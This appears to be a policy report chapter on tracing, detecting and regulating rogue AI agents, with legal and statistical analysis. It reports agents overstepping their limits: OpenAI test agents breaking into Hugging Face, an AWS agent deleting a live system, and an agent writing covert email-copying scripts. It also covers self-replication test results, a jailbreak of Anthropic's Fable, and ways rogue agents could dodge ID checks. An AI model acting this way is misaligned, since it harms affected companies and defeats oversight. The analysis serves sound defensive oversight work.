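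The Hugging Face agents had no such person behind them. OpenAI's staff launched the test, but nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, so naming the engineer who started the test would explain very little. The decision on June 27 to let the test continue may matter more. Whoever made it wasn't directing the agents, and only OpenAI's internal records would identify them.

### Which level each task needed

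| Task | What did the job in the Hugging Face case | Level of identity used | Would a reachable contact have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the activity at the victim | Canceling credentials and calling Modal | None | Yes, at Modal |
| Stop the activity at its source | Halting every run of the test, then every copy of the model | The test and the model | Yes, if the contact could halt the runs |
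| Warn other victims | Hugging Face's notice to all users, then OpenAI's search for other affected accounts | The company with the agents' records | Yes, if the contact was willing to search |
| Reconstruct events | Matching messages to transcripts | Agent instance | No, because it also takes preserved records |
| Assign responsibility | OpenAI's public admission | A legal entity | No, because a court or regulator needs a name |

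Stopping the agents required the least identifying information, but making sure that they had all stopped was harder. By July 23 OpenAI's staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family was shut down. They then found another version of the model still in light use and shut it down on July 29. To stop every agent, they needed a complete list of where the model was running, but they didn't need to tell one agent from another.

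Warnings could begin before anyone had identified the attacker. On July 16 Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access tokens, which would protect them no matter who had the old ones. But it saw only part of what the agents had done, so it couldn't warn people outside its platform. OpenAI could use its records to identify the Modal customer and the owner of the storage account at Organization 1. It could also tell the maker of Artifactory about the flaws the agents had exploited, which other companies using the software would need to fix.

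For both tasks, an accountable pseudonym would have worked as well as OpenAI's name. Suppose Hugging Face had known the agents' operator only as "Operator 4471" and had an emergency number that someone answered at all hours. It could have asked the operator to halt its agents, save its records, and check for other victims. This assumes the operator wanted to help. Hugging Face could not have checked the operator's answers, and might reasonably have wanted an outside body to know who the operator was.

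Reconstructing the incident was the only task that required telling agent instances apart, and only OpenAI and the investigators it admitted needed to do it. An instance number meaningful only inside OpenAI would have been enough, provided it appeared beside every message and action. The investigators then wouldn't have had to work out which instance wrote each message from its wording.

#### A name is only the start of assigning responsibility

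OpenAI named itself on July 21, so nobody else had to identify it. How the law should respond is still unclear. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late August, and Axios reports that other states' attorneys general have asked the company to preserve documents.

Schneier asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. He compares the incident to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped its creator's control. One of his readers replied that prosecutors proved intent in that case, but this incident looks more like recklessness. Everyone in that argument knows which company ran the agents. They disagree about what people at the company knew and intended, which an agent ID doesn't record.

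If OpenAI hadn't come forward, a legal name would have been much more useful. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement on July 16, when it had no suspect. Police could have asked Modal for its records, but the machine there belonged to another victim.

#### Provider or deploying organization?

In the Hugging Face and Medicare cases, OpenAI made the model, ran it on its own systems, and put the agents to work, so it was both the model provider and the deploying organization. These cases show that a company in both roles can stop the agents and supply the records, but they can't show which role matters more.

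If the travel company's agents had broken into Hugging Face while running on another firm's model, that firm and the travel company would each have held part of the record. Three companies might have had to compare records to make the connection that OpenAI and Hugging Face made on July 20, and the stolen credentials might have appeared in only one company's files.

In GTG-1002, the provider and the deploying organization were separate, and the provider did nearly all the useful work because the deploying organization was the attacker. The case is a good reason to be able to reach the provider when the deploying organization is hostile. It is much weaker evidence about ordinary accidents, in which the deploying organization wants to help and can see more of what its agents did than the provider can.

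## What detecting rogue agents needs

Hugging Face knew it had an intruder, but someone looking for rogue agents has to start with ordinary traffic in which nobody has found anything wrong yet. The signs to look for, and who can see them, depend on how the agent came to act outside anyone's authority or control.

### Three ways an agent can be rogue

An agent can exceed its authority while its operator is still able to stop it, as the Lisbon sub-agent did when it deleted the reservations. An ID check finds nothing wrong because the binding between the sub-agent and the travel company is intact, but the sub-agent's actions went beyond what the buyer permitted. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes an AWS coding agent that was given a routine bug fix in December 2025 and decided to delete and rebuild the live system, which caused a 13-hour outage.

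The deploying organization has the best chance of noticing a rogue agent, because it knows what the agent should be doing. Sometimes outsiders have nothing to notice. Hindustan Times' *'Significant loss of control'* describes an OpenAI agent that wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorized recipient but never ran them. Even when outsiders are affected, they may first hear of it from the operator. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations its agents may have affected as of September 26.

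An agent can also keep running after its operator has stopped overseeing it. Suppose the travel consultant closes her business but forgets an agent that watches room prices and rebooks when they fall, on a server she has paid for until next year. The binding to her still passes every check, but she no longer monitors the agent or responds to messages about it. The cloud host might notice when a payment fails, and whoever issued her credential might notice when she stops answering. The supplier probably wouldn't notice until something went wrong and it tried to reach her.

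Finally, an agent can run on computers whose owners never authorized it. If the Lisbon sub-agent copied itself to a hijacked server, the copy would have no binding to a responsible party, or a false one to the server's owner. The owner or the cloud host could notice the extra work or the bill. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* describes an agent that the security company Symantec caught with a decoy in the summer of 2026. It ran on hijacked AI services at their owners' expense, and its instructions allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval. Criminals had built and launched it, so it hadn't escaped, but an escaped agent would have caused its victims the same problem.

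### A lease that someone has to renew

One proposal is to treat a missing or expired binding as a warning. Chan and colleagues suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that a certification system could warn others away from agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers flag websites without HTTPS encryption. Chrome began labelling all such websites "Not secure" in July 2018, when most web traffic already used HTTPS. If Chrome had done this years earlier, the label would have appeared on so many harmless sites that people would have learned to ignore it.

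A binding can only expire if it has an end date. A lease is a binding that ends unless a responsible party renews it, and it could work like this:

1. The travel company registers the purchasing agent with an issuer and gives a contact who can stop it. The issuer grants a 30-day lease.
2. During the lease, the company's software collects a new credential for the agent every hour. Sub-agents get credentials under the same lease, and none can outlast it.
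3. Before the 30 days end, the contact confirms that the agent is still the company's, is still needed and is doing its job. The contact does this with a key that the agent can't reach.
4. If nobody confirms, the issuer stops supplying credentials, and within an hour the agent has only an expired one.

The monthly confirmation matters because a script can renew a credential forever. If the consultant's server renewed her agent's lease automatically, the agent would appear legitimate long after she left. But asking a person to confirm every hour would lead to hurried approvals.

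When a lease lapses, the supplier could stop the agent from making new bookings, canceling anything or changing its account, while still letting it read its existing orders. It should also let the agent finish or undo any transaction under way, because cutting off an agent that has canceled 300 rooms but not yet rebooked them could do more harm than letting it continue. The supplier would then message the contact and, if nobody replied within a day, refuse all the agent's requests and keep its logs. A cloud host could follow the same schedule and pause the agent's machine without erasing it.

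A lease does little to stop an agent that exceeds its authority, because the travel company would have renewed the purchasing agent's lease in good faith that morning. A lease works best against an agent whose operator has disappeared.

### How much a missing ID reveals

Suppose that 1 agent in 100,000 is rogue and that no rogue agent has a valid ID. Let r be the share of agents that are rogue, and c the share of legitimate agents that carry a valid ID. The probability that an agent without an ID is rogue is:

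r ÷ [r + (1 − r)(1 − c)]

Theenforcer of an ID system can't assume that an agent without an ID is rogue, because some legitimate agents also lack IDs. If 10 million agents include 100 rogue ones without IDs, and half of the legitimate agents carry IDs, about 5 million legitimate agents don't, so the probability that an agent without an ID is rogue is about 1 in 50,000. If 99% of legitimate agents carry IDs, about 100,000 don't, and the probability is about 1 in 1,000. At 99.99%, only about 1,000 don't, and the probability rises to about 1 in 11.

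Some rogue agents will have stolen credentials. If s is the share of rogue agents that hold one that still works, the probability becomes:

r(1 − s) ÷ [r(1 − s) + (1 − r)(1 − c)]

| Legitimate agents with IDs | Chance that an agent without an ID is rogue, if no rogue agents have stolen IDs | If half do | If 90% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
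| 99.99% | 1 in 11 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 101 |

ID theft makes the warning less reliable and also lets rogue agents avoid triggering it. If 90 of the 100 rogue agents have stolen IDs, a service that stops every agent without an ID will miss those 90, however many legitimate agents carry IDs.

The table's figures also depend on the service being able to tell which visitors are agents. Chan and colleagues point out that a service that also deals with ordinary software would have trouble requiring IDs, since those programs don't have them. Suppose a million ordinary scripts use the same services as the 10 million agents. Even if 99.99% of legitimate agents carry IDs, a visitor without one then has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being rogue. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents, where a service could require IDs more easily. But a rogue agent could avoid the channel by posing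 as a script or a person.

For now, and probably for years, a missing ID justifies only mild precautions. If 1 in 1,000 agents without an ID is rogue, a service that restricts them all inconveniences about 1,000 legitimate agents for each rogue one. That may be reasonable for a lower spending limit, but not for a ban.

A missing ID is more useful alongside a second sign. If some behavior is 100 times as common among rogue agents as among legitimate ones, seeing it in an agent without an ID raises the probability that the agent is rogue from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 11, provided the two signs are independent. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists, who favored two signs: doing far more than the task requires, such as deleting thousands of reservations to make one booking, and using very sophisticated methods for a trivial goal. Bollinger and colleagues give little weight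 to nonstop or inhumanly fast activity, because it is easy to mimic. Many legitimate agents also work all night. The researchers haven't tested any of these signs against a confirmed case of an AI escaping human control, because they know of none.

### What each party can see

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying organization | The agent's task, permissions and logs | Copies running elsewhere, or agents that employees started without telling it |
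| Model provider | What goes into and comes out of its model, across many customers | What the agent's actions did in the outside world, or anything run on downloaded weights |
| Cloud host | Who rents each machine, how hard it works, what it connects to and who pays | The agent's instructions, or the contents of encrypted traffic |
| Counterparty | The agent's requests to its own service, and any credential | What the agent was told to do, or what it does elsewhere |

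Only the deploying organization can easily compare what an agent did with what it was allowed to do. If that organization has disappeared, the other three have to rely on indirect signs such as unpaid bills and unanswered messages.

Bollinger and colleagues think the most reliable way to detect rogue agents is to look at the traffic between agents and the companies that run the most capable models. An agent that depends on one of these models has to send each step of its reasoning to one of a few companies. If a hospital's booking server starts calling a language model at 3 a.m. and nobody there set that up, that traffic is a reason to investigate. But Bollinger and colleagues rate the method's feasibility as only medium, and the companies that can see the traffic aren't the ones now watching for AI escaping control.

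An agent that runs an open-weight model on the same machine sends no such traffic. The cloud host may then be the only company able to notice the agent, and a home computer has no cloud host. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud companies verify their customers' identities and log how they use computing power. That would help to find whoever rented a machine, but the proposal is about the huge amounts of computing power needed to train advanced models, so its thresholds would miss an agent that runs on a single graphics processor.

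### Can agents keep themselves running?

Detection is urgent only if an agent could survive outside its developer's control for long enough to matter. Evidence from 2025 and 2026 suggests that models can do more and more of the tasks this requires, but there is no public evidence that any model has combined them all in the real world.

The UK's AISI tracks these skills with *RepliBench*, a set of tests that includes obtaining money and computing power, copying a model to new machines and keeping it running there. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tests. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They were best at the early stages, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled to keep access to it. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. It also warns in *5 key findings from our first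 Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could copy itself across the internet or would try to. These results are more than a year old, and newer models are probably better.

In May 2026, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported an experiment in which models broke into computers and launched working copies there. *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines* (Min, 2026) describes a small open-weight model that spread across computers in four countries in under three hours after a single prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81% of its tests, but it installed an open-weight model instead of itself because its own weights aren't public. The researchers had planted security flaws in the target computers, and real networks often have monitoring that the test computers lacked. The experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication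 hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks.

Anthropic later studied whether models could spread without a data center. According to Banyan Hill's *The AI That Refuses to Die*, an investment newsletter, the researchers ran a model across 15 cheap TV boxes at 0.39 tokens a second. At that speed, a 1,000-token reply takes about 43 minutes. In a separate test, a larger model spread a smaller one through a simplified network of eight virtual devices. The study didn't show a small model spreading by itself across household devices, though the researchers expected small models to have the necessary skills by the end of 2026.

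Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, concludes that AI agents have already broken out of their own systems and into other people's, as OpenAI's did in July, but that a full escape is still hypothetical. That may change, as METR expects that rogue deployments could become substantially more robust within months (quoted in Vermes, *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced*).

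### Why a contact is more useful than a name

A legal name doesn't show whether anyone still controls an agent. The consultant's name was correct when she registered her agent, and it stays correct after she closes her business or dies. If her agent copies itself to a hijacked server, the server's account is in the victim's name. The supplier can find the buyer's name in a log and still not know who can stop the Lisbon sub-agent tonight.

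A live contact can provide new evidence by confirming that an agent is still under control. Suppose an issuer has 100,000 agents on monthly leases. One is rogue and has nobody to renew its lease, and the operators of 1,000 others forget to renew theirs. A lapsed lease then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of belonging to the rogue agent. If the issuer messages the contact for each lapsed lease and 99% of the forgetful operators reply within a day, only 10 legitimate agents remain alongside the rogue one. This raises the probability to 1 in 11 without the issuer needing to know anyone's name.

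The contact could equally be a company's security desk or the holder of an accountable pseudonym. "Operator 4471" can renew a lease, answer a message and shut down an agent as well as a named person can. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) proposes "Know Your Agent" checks for businesses that deal with agents. These would establish the legal person ultimately behind each agent, a human owner, a rule for escalating problems and a way to pause the agent. For detection, the escalation rule and the pause control are much more useful than the legal person's identity. A name becomes important if the operator answers but refuses to stop the agent, and an opening procedure can then reveal the name behind the pseudonym.

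The contact has to be out of the agent's reach. An agent that can read and send the travel company's email could tell the issuer that everything is fine. So the issuer should use a separate channel, such as a phone call or a hardware key that a person has to touch.

### What if a rogue agent gets a valid ID?

A capable rogue agent would have good reason to steal, buy or forge a valid identity. The models that *RepliBench* first tested in 2025 struggled with the identity checks that financial companies use, but relying on that weakness would be unwise. AISI's agents had already invented several people on GitHub by the summer of 2026.

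If IDs are easy to get, they could even attract untrustworthy applicants. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices. Certified websites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones, perhaps because dishonest sites had more to gain from looking safe.

Even so, a rogue agent that needs an ID is easier to catch than one that doesn't. With a lease, it has to keep up the deception. If each monthly confirmation has a 20% chance of exposing a false operator, about 7% of false operators would get through a year. The true figure could be much higher, because a trick that works once may keep working.

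The real owner of a stolen identity could also spot the false registration in a public log of credentials. If issuers limit how many agents each holder can register, a rogue agent that wants 1,000 copies of itself has to steal or buy many identities, and each one gives someone another chance to notice.

These measures work only if an agent has trouble operating without an ID. Arbel and colleagues would shut unregistered agents out of the legitimate financial system, and might make businesses that fail to check credentials share liability for the harm an agent causes. An agent that can't pay for computing power would have to steal it, which gives the machine's owner a reason to investigate. But the agent might find a human accomplice to rent machines for it, and that person could confirm the lease every month and answer every call. An ID check wouldn't expose that arrangement, so the cloud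 host and the model provider would still have to watch what the agent does.

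## What state oversight needs

If a human accomplice rents machines for a rogue agent, a company can close the accomplice's account, but only a state can search the accomplice's house. States can also make companies keep records, admit inspectors and answer questions. How much a state needs to know about agents depends on which of five goals it is pursuing.

| What the state wants to do | Least revealing information that serves it | Whose name the state needs |
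|---|---|---|
| Know how many agents operate, and where | Totals by industry and type of task | Nobody's, except deploying organizations in sensitive sectors |
| Supervise model developers | Owners, contacts, test results and incident reports | The model provider |
| Restrict who may use a dangerous capability | Whether a user or organization qualifies | Usually the deploying organization |
| Investigate a crime | The records of one agent | One organization or person, once there is a case |
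| Verify commitments between states | Which models run in which large data centers | Model providers and data-center owners |

### Counting agents

A register of every agent instance would be a poor way to count agents. Suppose the travel company starts its 40 sub-agents once a day and each runs for six minutes. The register would gain 14,600 entries a year from this one company, but an average of only about 0.17 sub-agents would be running at any moment (40 runs × 6 minutes ÷ 1,440 minutes in a day).

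A statistics office could instead ask a sample of companies how many hours their agents ran last month and what the agents were allowed to do, then publish only totals. The US Census Bureau already surveys businesses about their use of AI, and the law bars it from releasing any one company's answers. Model providers and cloud hosts could supply totals to check the survey results. This approach would miss agents on hijacked machines, as would a register.

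Regulators need more than totals where a mistake could be disastrous. If agents can switch power lines on and off, the regulator needs to know which companies deploy them and whom to call at any hour. One entry for each type of agent a company deploys would be enough, however many copies the company runs.

### What the law already reaches

#### Model providers

Most current law applies to model providers. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that supply general-purpose models to keep technical documentation and show it to the EU's AI Office on request. Companies outside the EU generally have to appoint a representative there. If training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations, the provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and normally has to assess the model's risks and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to fine these providers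 since August 2026. None of these duties requires a provider to hand over a list of its customers or their agents.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final amendments as Senate Bill 8828, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must register if they train models using more than 10²⁶ operations and those models are developed, deployed or operating in the state. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the registration portal is already open.

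The Assembly's version of the amendments, available from the New York State Senate, requires a developer to file every name it does business under, its main address, and its New York offices. A privately held developer must also name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. Every developer must name three contacts and renew the filing every two years or when something important changes. The contacts must handle government inquiries, but the text doesn't require them to be able to stop an agent.

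Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report gives the date, a short description, why the incident qualifies, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use. It doesn't have to identify an agent instance, a deploying organization or a user.

Losing control of a model must be reported only if someone is killed or injured. OpenAI's agents injured nobody at Hugging Face, so under this text OpenAI might not have had to report the intrusion. It would have had to if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could dispute whether the incident met that test.

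Illinois' SB 315, which also starts in 2027, imposes similar duties and adds independent safety audits, according to The Paypers. An auditor can check a developer's safety work without giving the state the names of the developer's customers.

#### Deploying organizations

The law covers fewer of the organizations that deploy agents. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) notes that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't automatically make a business subject to the developer rules, so the travel company could run thousands of agents without registering anything.

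The EU is building a database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan. An agent that books hotels wouldn't normally be in it. The company that develops a high-risk system must register it, and public authorities must register their use of one, but a business that buys one usually doesn't have to register. Anyone can search most of the database, but only the Commission and certain national authorities can see entries on policing, migration and border control. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for these systems to December 2027, so the database will probably be of little use to regulators before then.

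#### Individuals

States mostly leave checks on individuals to companies. A person whose agent moves money, for example, has usually passed a bank's customer check. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring cloud companies to verify the identities of their foreign customers, but a year later it hadn't finalized the rule.

To investigate a crime, police can start from one agent and ask the company that holds its records. A 1986 US law lets them require a provider to preserve an account's records for 90 days, without a judge's approval. They can get basic details such as a customer's name with a subpoena, but they generally need a warrant for the content of messages. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it believed was the first US warrant asking OpenAI to identify a user from his prompts. During an undercover investigation of a child-abuse site, a suspect had told an investigator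 what he had typed into ChatGPT. The investigators didn't need a register of ChatGPT users to ask for his account details. Asking the provider doesn't work if it has deleted the records or if the suspect runs the model himself.

### Eighteen days in June

In June 2026 the US government tried to restrict a capability by nationality. Anthropic had released two versions of one model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. Researchers at Amazon found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

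At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to get a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The order covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), relaying Bloomberg's report on the letter, says that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties.

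The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted them to do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

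The two sides still disagree about how serious the danger was. Anthropic says that several weaker models, including some from other companies, found the same flaws when it tested them, though it had an interest in that result. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a congressional committee in July that the government had assessed the risks itself. According to S&P Global (2026), he also said that other agencies hadn't reviewed the order and didn't need to.

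On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of organizations from the license for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list included more than 100 organizations, among them major companies and government agencies. Foreign employees of these organizations and of Anthropic could also use the model. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) adds that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time.

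Fable stayed unavailable until Lutnick withdrew all the controls on June 30, and users got it back the next day. The order lasted 18 days, but the listed organizations had approval to use Mythos again after 14.

#### Would nationality checks have helped?

Biometric Update describes the shutdown as an example of how weak identity checks can turn a targeted order into a blanket one. That is partly right, because Anthropic could have kept serving Americans if it had already verified every user's status.

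But checking passports wouldn't have been enough. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the export rules don't treat US permanent residents as foreign nationals. A French engineer with a green card could therefore use Fable, while a colleague on a temporary work visa couldn't. Anthropic would have needed to know each user's immigration status, which can change.

Even a good check makes many mistakes when it is applied to millions of people. Suppose Fable had 100 million users, 30 million of whom were allowed to use it, and the check was right 99% of the time for both groups. It would have locked out 300,000 people who qualified and let in 700,000 who didn't. Letting in each of those 700,000 might have violated the order.

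Agents make this even harder. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warns that companies might have to control who reaches a restricted model through internal tools, autonomous agents and any other software that sends it requests. If the purchasing agent ran on Fable, Anthropic would see the travel company's account, but not that the buyer was a Canadian on a work visa or that a timer had started that morning's run with nobody directing it. The travel company would have had to check everyone whose work could trigger a call to the model, including contractors.

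The buyer could have used a verifiable credential to prove that she qualified without revealing her name or nationality, and her agent could have passed on the proof. But someone would have had to check her documents first, and to issue millions of these credentials before anyone knew such an order was coming.

Employers also take a legal risk when they sort staff by citizenship. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 after the US Justice Department accused it of demanding unnecessary documents from lawful residents, partly because it had mixed its export checks with its hiring paperwork.

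Neither part of the solution identified individual users to the government. For Mythos, Lutnick approved organizations and left them to manage their own staff. For Fable, Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often. Nationality was a crude test of danger, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. The episode supports approving organizations more than it supports checking everyone's nationality.

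The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely isn't an export. A bill before Congress would give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may lack that power now. The government's best reply is probably that remote users could copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training a copy on the answers. Harvard Law Review finds this unconvincing because, under the rules, potential access to a technology doesn't by itself count as releasing it.

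A company that had used Fable and has employees in Canada sued on June 23 to overturn the order. If courts accept the government's theory, many US companies that sell AI services may have to find out which of their users are foreign.

### Plans to register agents

Several governments and standards bodies are working on identities for agents themselves. China's plan is the most ambitious of those compared here. Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*, citing the South China Morning Post, describes a seven-part national standard for connecting agents, with one system for managing all their identities. Companies would be able to connect to it, which seems to make joining voluntary, though China can make a national standard compulsory. It isn't clear whether the new standard will use the separate Chinese identity system in which two state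 bodies each hold half of the record.

Estonia plans to give agents digital identities, according to the same article. Estonians already use state-issued digital identities to sign contracts and file taxes, so the state could link each agent to a person or company it has already identified. That would make tracing easy and anonymity difficult. But Estonia also lets people see online which agencies have looked at their records in many state databases. An agent register with the same feature would let an owner notice an unexplained search and complain.

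Singapore's guidance on agents is not binding. The Singapore Consensus, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), includes the principle of traceable identity that came out of the May 2026 meeting there. It is a statement by researchers and others in the field, not a policy document. Singapore's government published its own voluntary framework for agents in January 2026.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency that sets technical standards, launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and agents in July 2026. Biometric Update reports that 54 governments back it. Its work goes to the ITU's security group, which has gone from eight projects on agents to 25 in a year. Those projects also cover monitoring agents' behavior, keeping records that others can audit, and suspending agents. In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity center has asked companies how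 existing identity standards could work for agents.

| Scheme | What goes on record | Who can look it up | Is it binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's interconnection standard | Agents, in one identity system | Unclear | Apparently optional for companies |
| Estonia's plan | Agents | Unclear | Not yet, since it is only a plan |
| Singapore's guidance | Whatever each company records | Mainly the company itself | No |
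| ITU focus group | Nothing | Nobody | Only if a country writes the resulting standards into law |
| NIST center's consultation | Nothing | Nobody | No |

For oversight, the second and third columns matter more than the technology. A state could use the same ITU standard to run a register that only a judge can open, or one that any police officer can search.

### Checking what other states do

Governments have begun to discuss promises to each other about AI. In September 2026, 22 leaders signed a call for mandatory testing of the most capable models before release, and for UN members to explore an international body that could verify that testing. The United States and China didn't sign. Singapore's foreign minister then proposed a UN convention, modeled on the ITU for technical standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency for verification. By November 23, 58 legislators from 36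 countries had signed a declaration in support, according to Biometric Update.

Arms control shows when individual identifiers are useful. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia gave each long-range missile and heavy bomber its own identifier, which inspectors could check against a list. This worked because neither country could quickly build large numbers of missiles. A country can start a thousand agents in seconds, so a list of agents would be out of date almost immediately.

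Data centers are much easier to count, since they take years to build and use enormous amounts of power. To check a promise to pause large training runs, inspectors would need to know where the big data centers are and what they are running. To check a promise to test models before release, they would need the developer's name and a way to confirm that the model in use is the one evaluators tested, such as the hardware attestation described earlier. Neither task requires a list of users or agents.

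A state might promise not to use AI agents to attack hospitals. If it meant to break that promise, it wouldn't register the agents it used, so other countries would have to rely on tracing the attack afterwards.

### How much access should states have?

The case for state access is that companies' own checks aren't enough. Each company decides who counts as a trusted user and may be slow to report its own mistakes, as OpenAI was in the Medicare portal case. An Australian government review found that the agent hadn't accessed any sensitive personal data, but the review couldn't begin until OpenAI reported the access. A duty to tell the affected government within days would have helped, and it requires identifying only the company that ran the agent.

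The danger of **surveillance** grows with the amount of detail a state holds permanently. If Sarah had to register her household assistant by name, officials could link her name to the trail its ID leaves across websites. It is safer for companies to hold the names and for officials to request them one at a time. Officials should normally need a judge's approval, tell the person afterwards, and publish how many names they obtain. The US Department of Homeland Security has used subpoenas to identify critics, which is a good reason to require a judge's approval.

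A state may also repurpose records that it collected for a good reason. Singapore's government told people that it would use data from its Covid-19 contact-tracing app only to trace contacts. In January 2021 it admitted that police could also get the data for criminal investigations, and had already used it in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes, but by then most residents had joined the program.

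The usual safeguard is a law that lists the permitted uses of data before collection starts and sets a date for deletion. New York's approach is looser. Under the Assembly text published by the New York State Senate, the state's AI office may share incident reports and summaries of risk assessments with other government bodies at its discretion. This is less worrying because the reports are about models and needn't name users. If the state later decides to add users' names, it should tighten the rule first.

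**Foreign demands** are the hardest to control. A foreign government can send a legal request, put pressure on a company that operates in its territory, or bribe someone. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter employee of acting as an agent for Saudi Arabia, which had paid him for information about accounts that criticized its government. A national register of agents and their owners would be a better target. The best protection is for the state to hold fewer names. It could also refuse foreign requests unless a domestic judge approves them, and record every search by its own staff. Dividing the power to identify who is behind a pseudonym between countries also helps, but it slows investigations.

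#### Limits on emergency orders

The June order raises a different worry because the government acted through a private letter to one company. At the July hearing, Representative Gregory Meeks objected to making major policy this way when public rules could apply equally to everyone. Kessler told another member that companies now know his bureau has tools to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the voluntary process for sharing models before release.

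Legal researcher Federico Fusco proposes a narrower system in a November 2026 paper described by Biometric Update. Developers would confidentially notify a regulator, assess the risks and limit access, but only if a model has serious cyber capability and people could foreseeably be exposed to harm. This system would spare most small developers, but it would still need a rule for emergencies, when the government may have to act before it finishes checking the evidence.

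One option is an order that ends after seven days unless a judge renews it. In June, that would have given the government a week to examine Amazon's report. If a judge had then found the evidence too weak, Fable could have been back on June 19.
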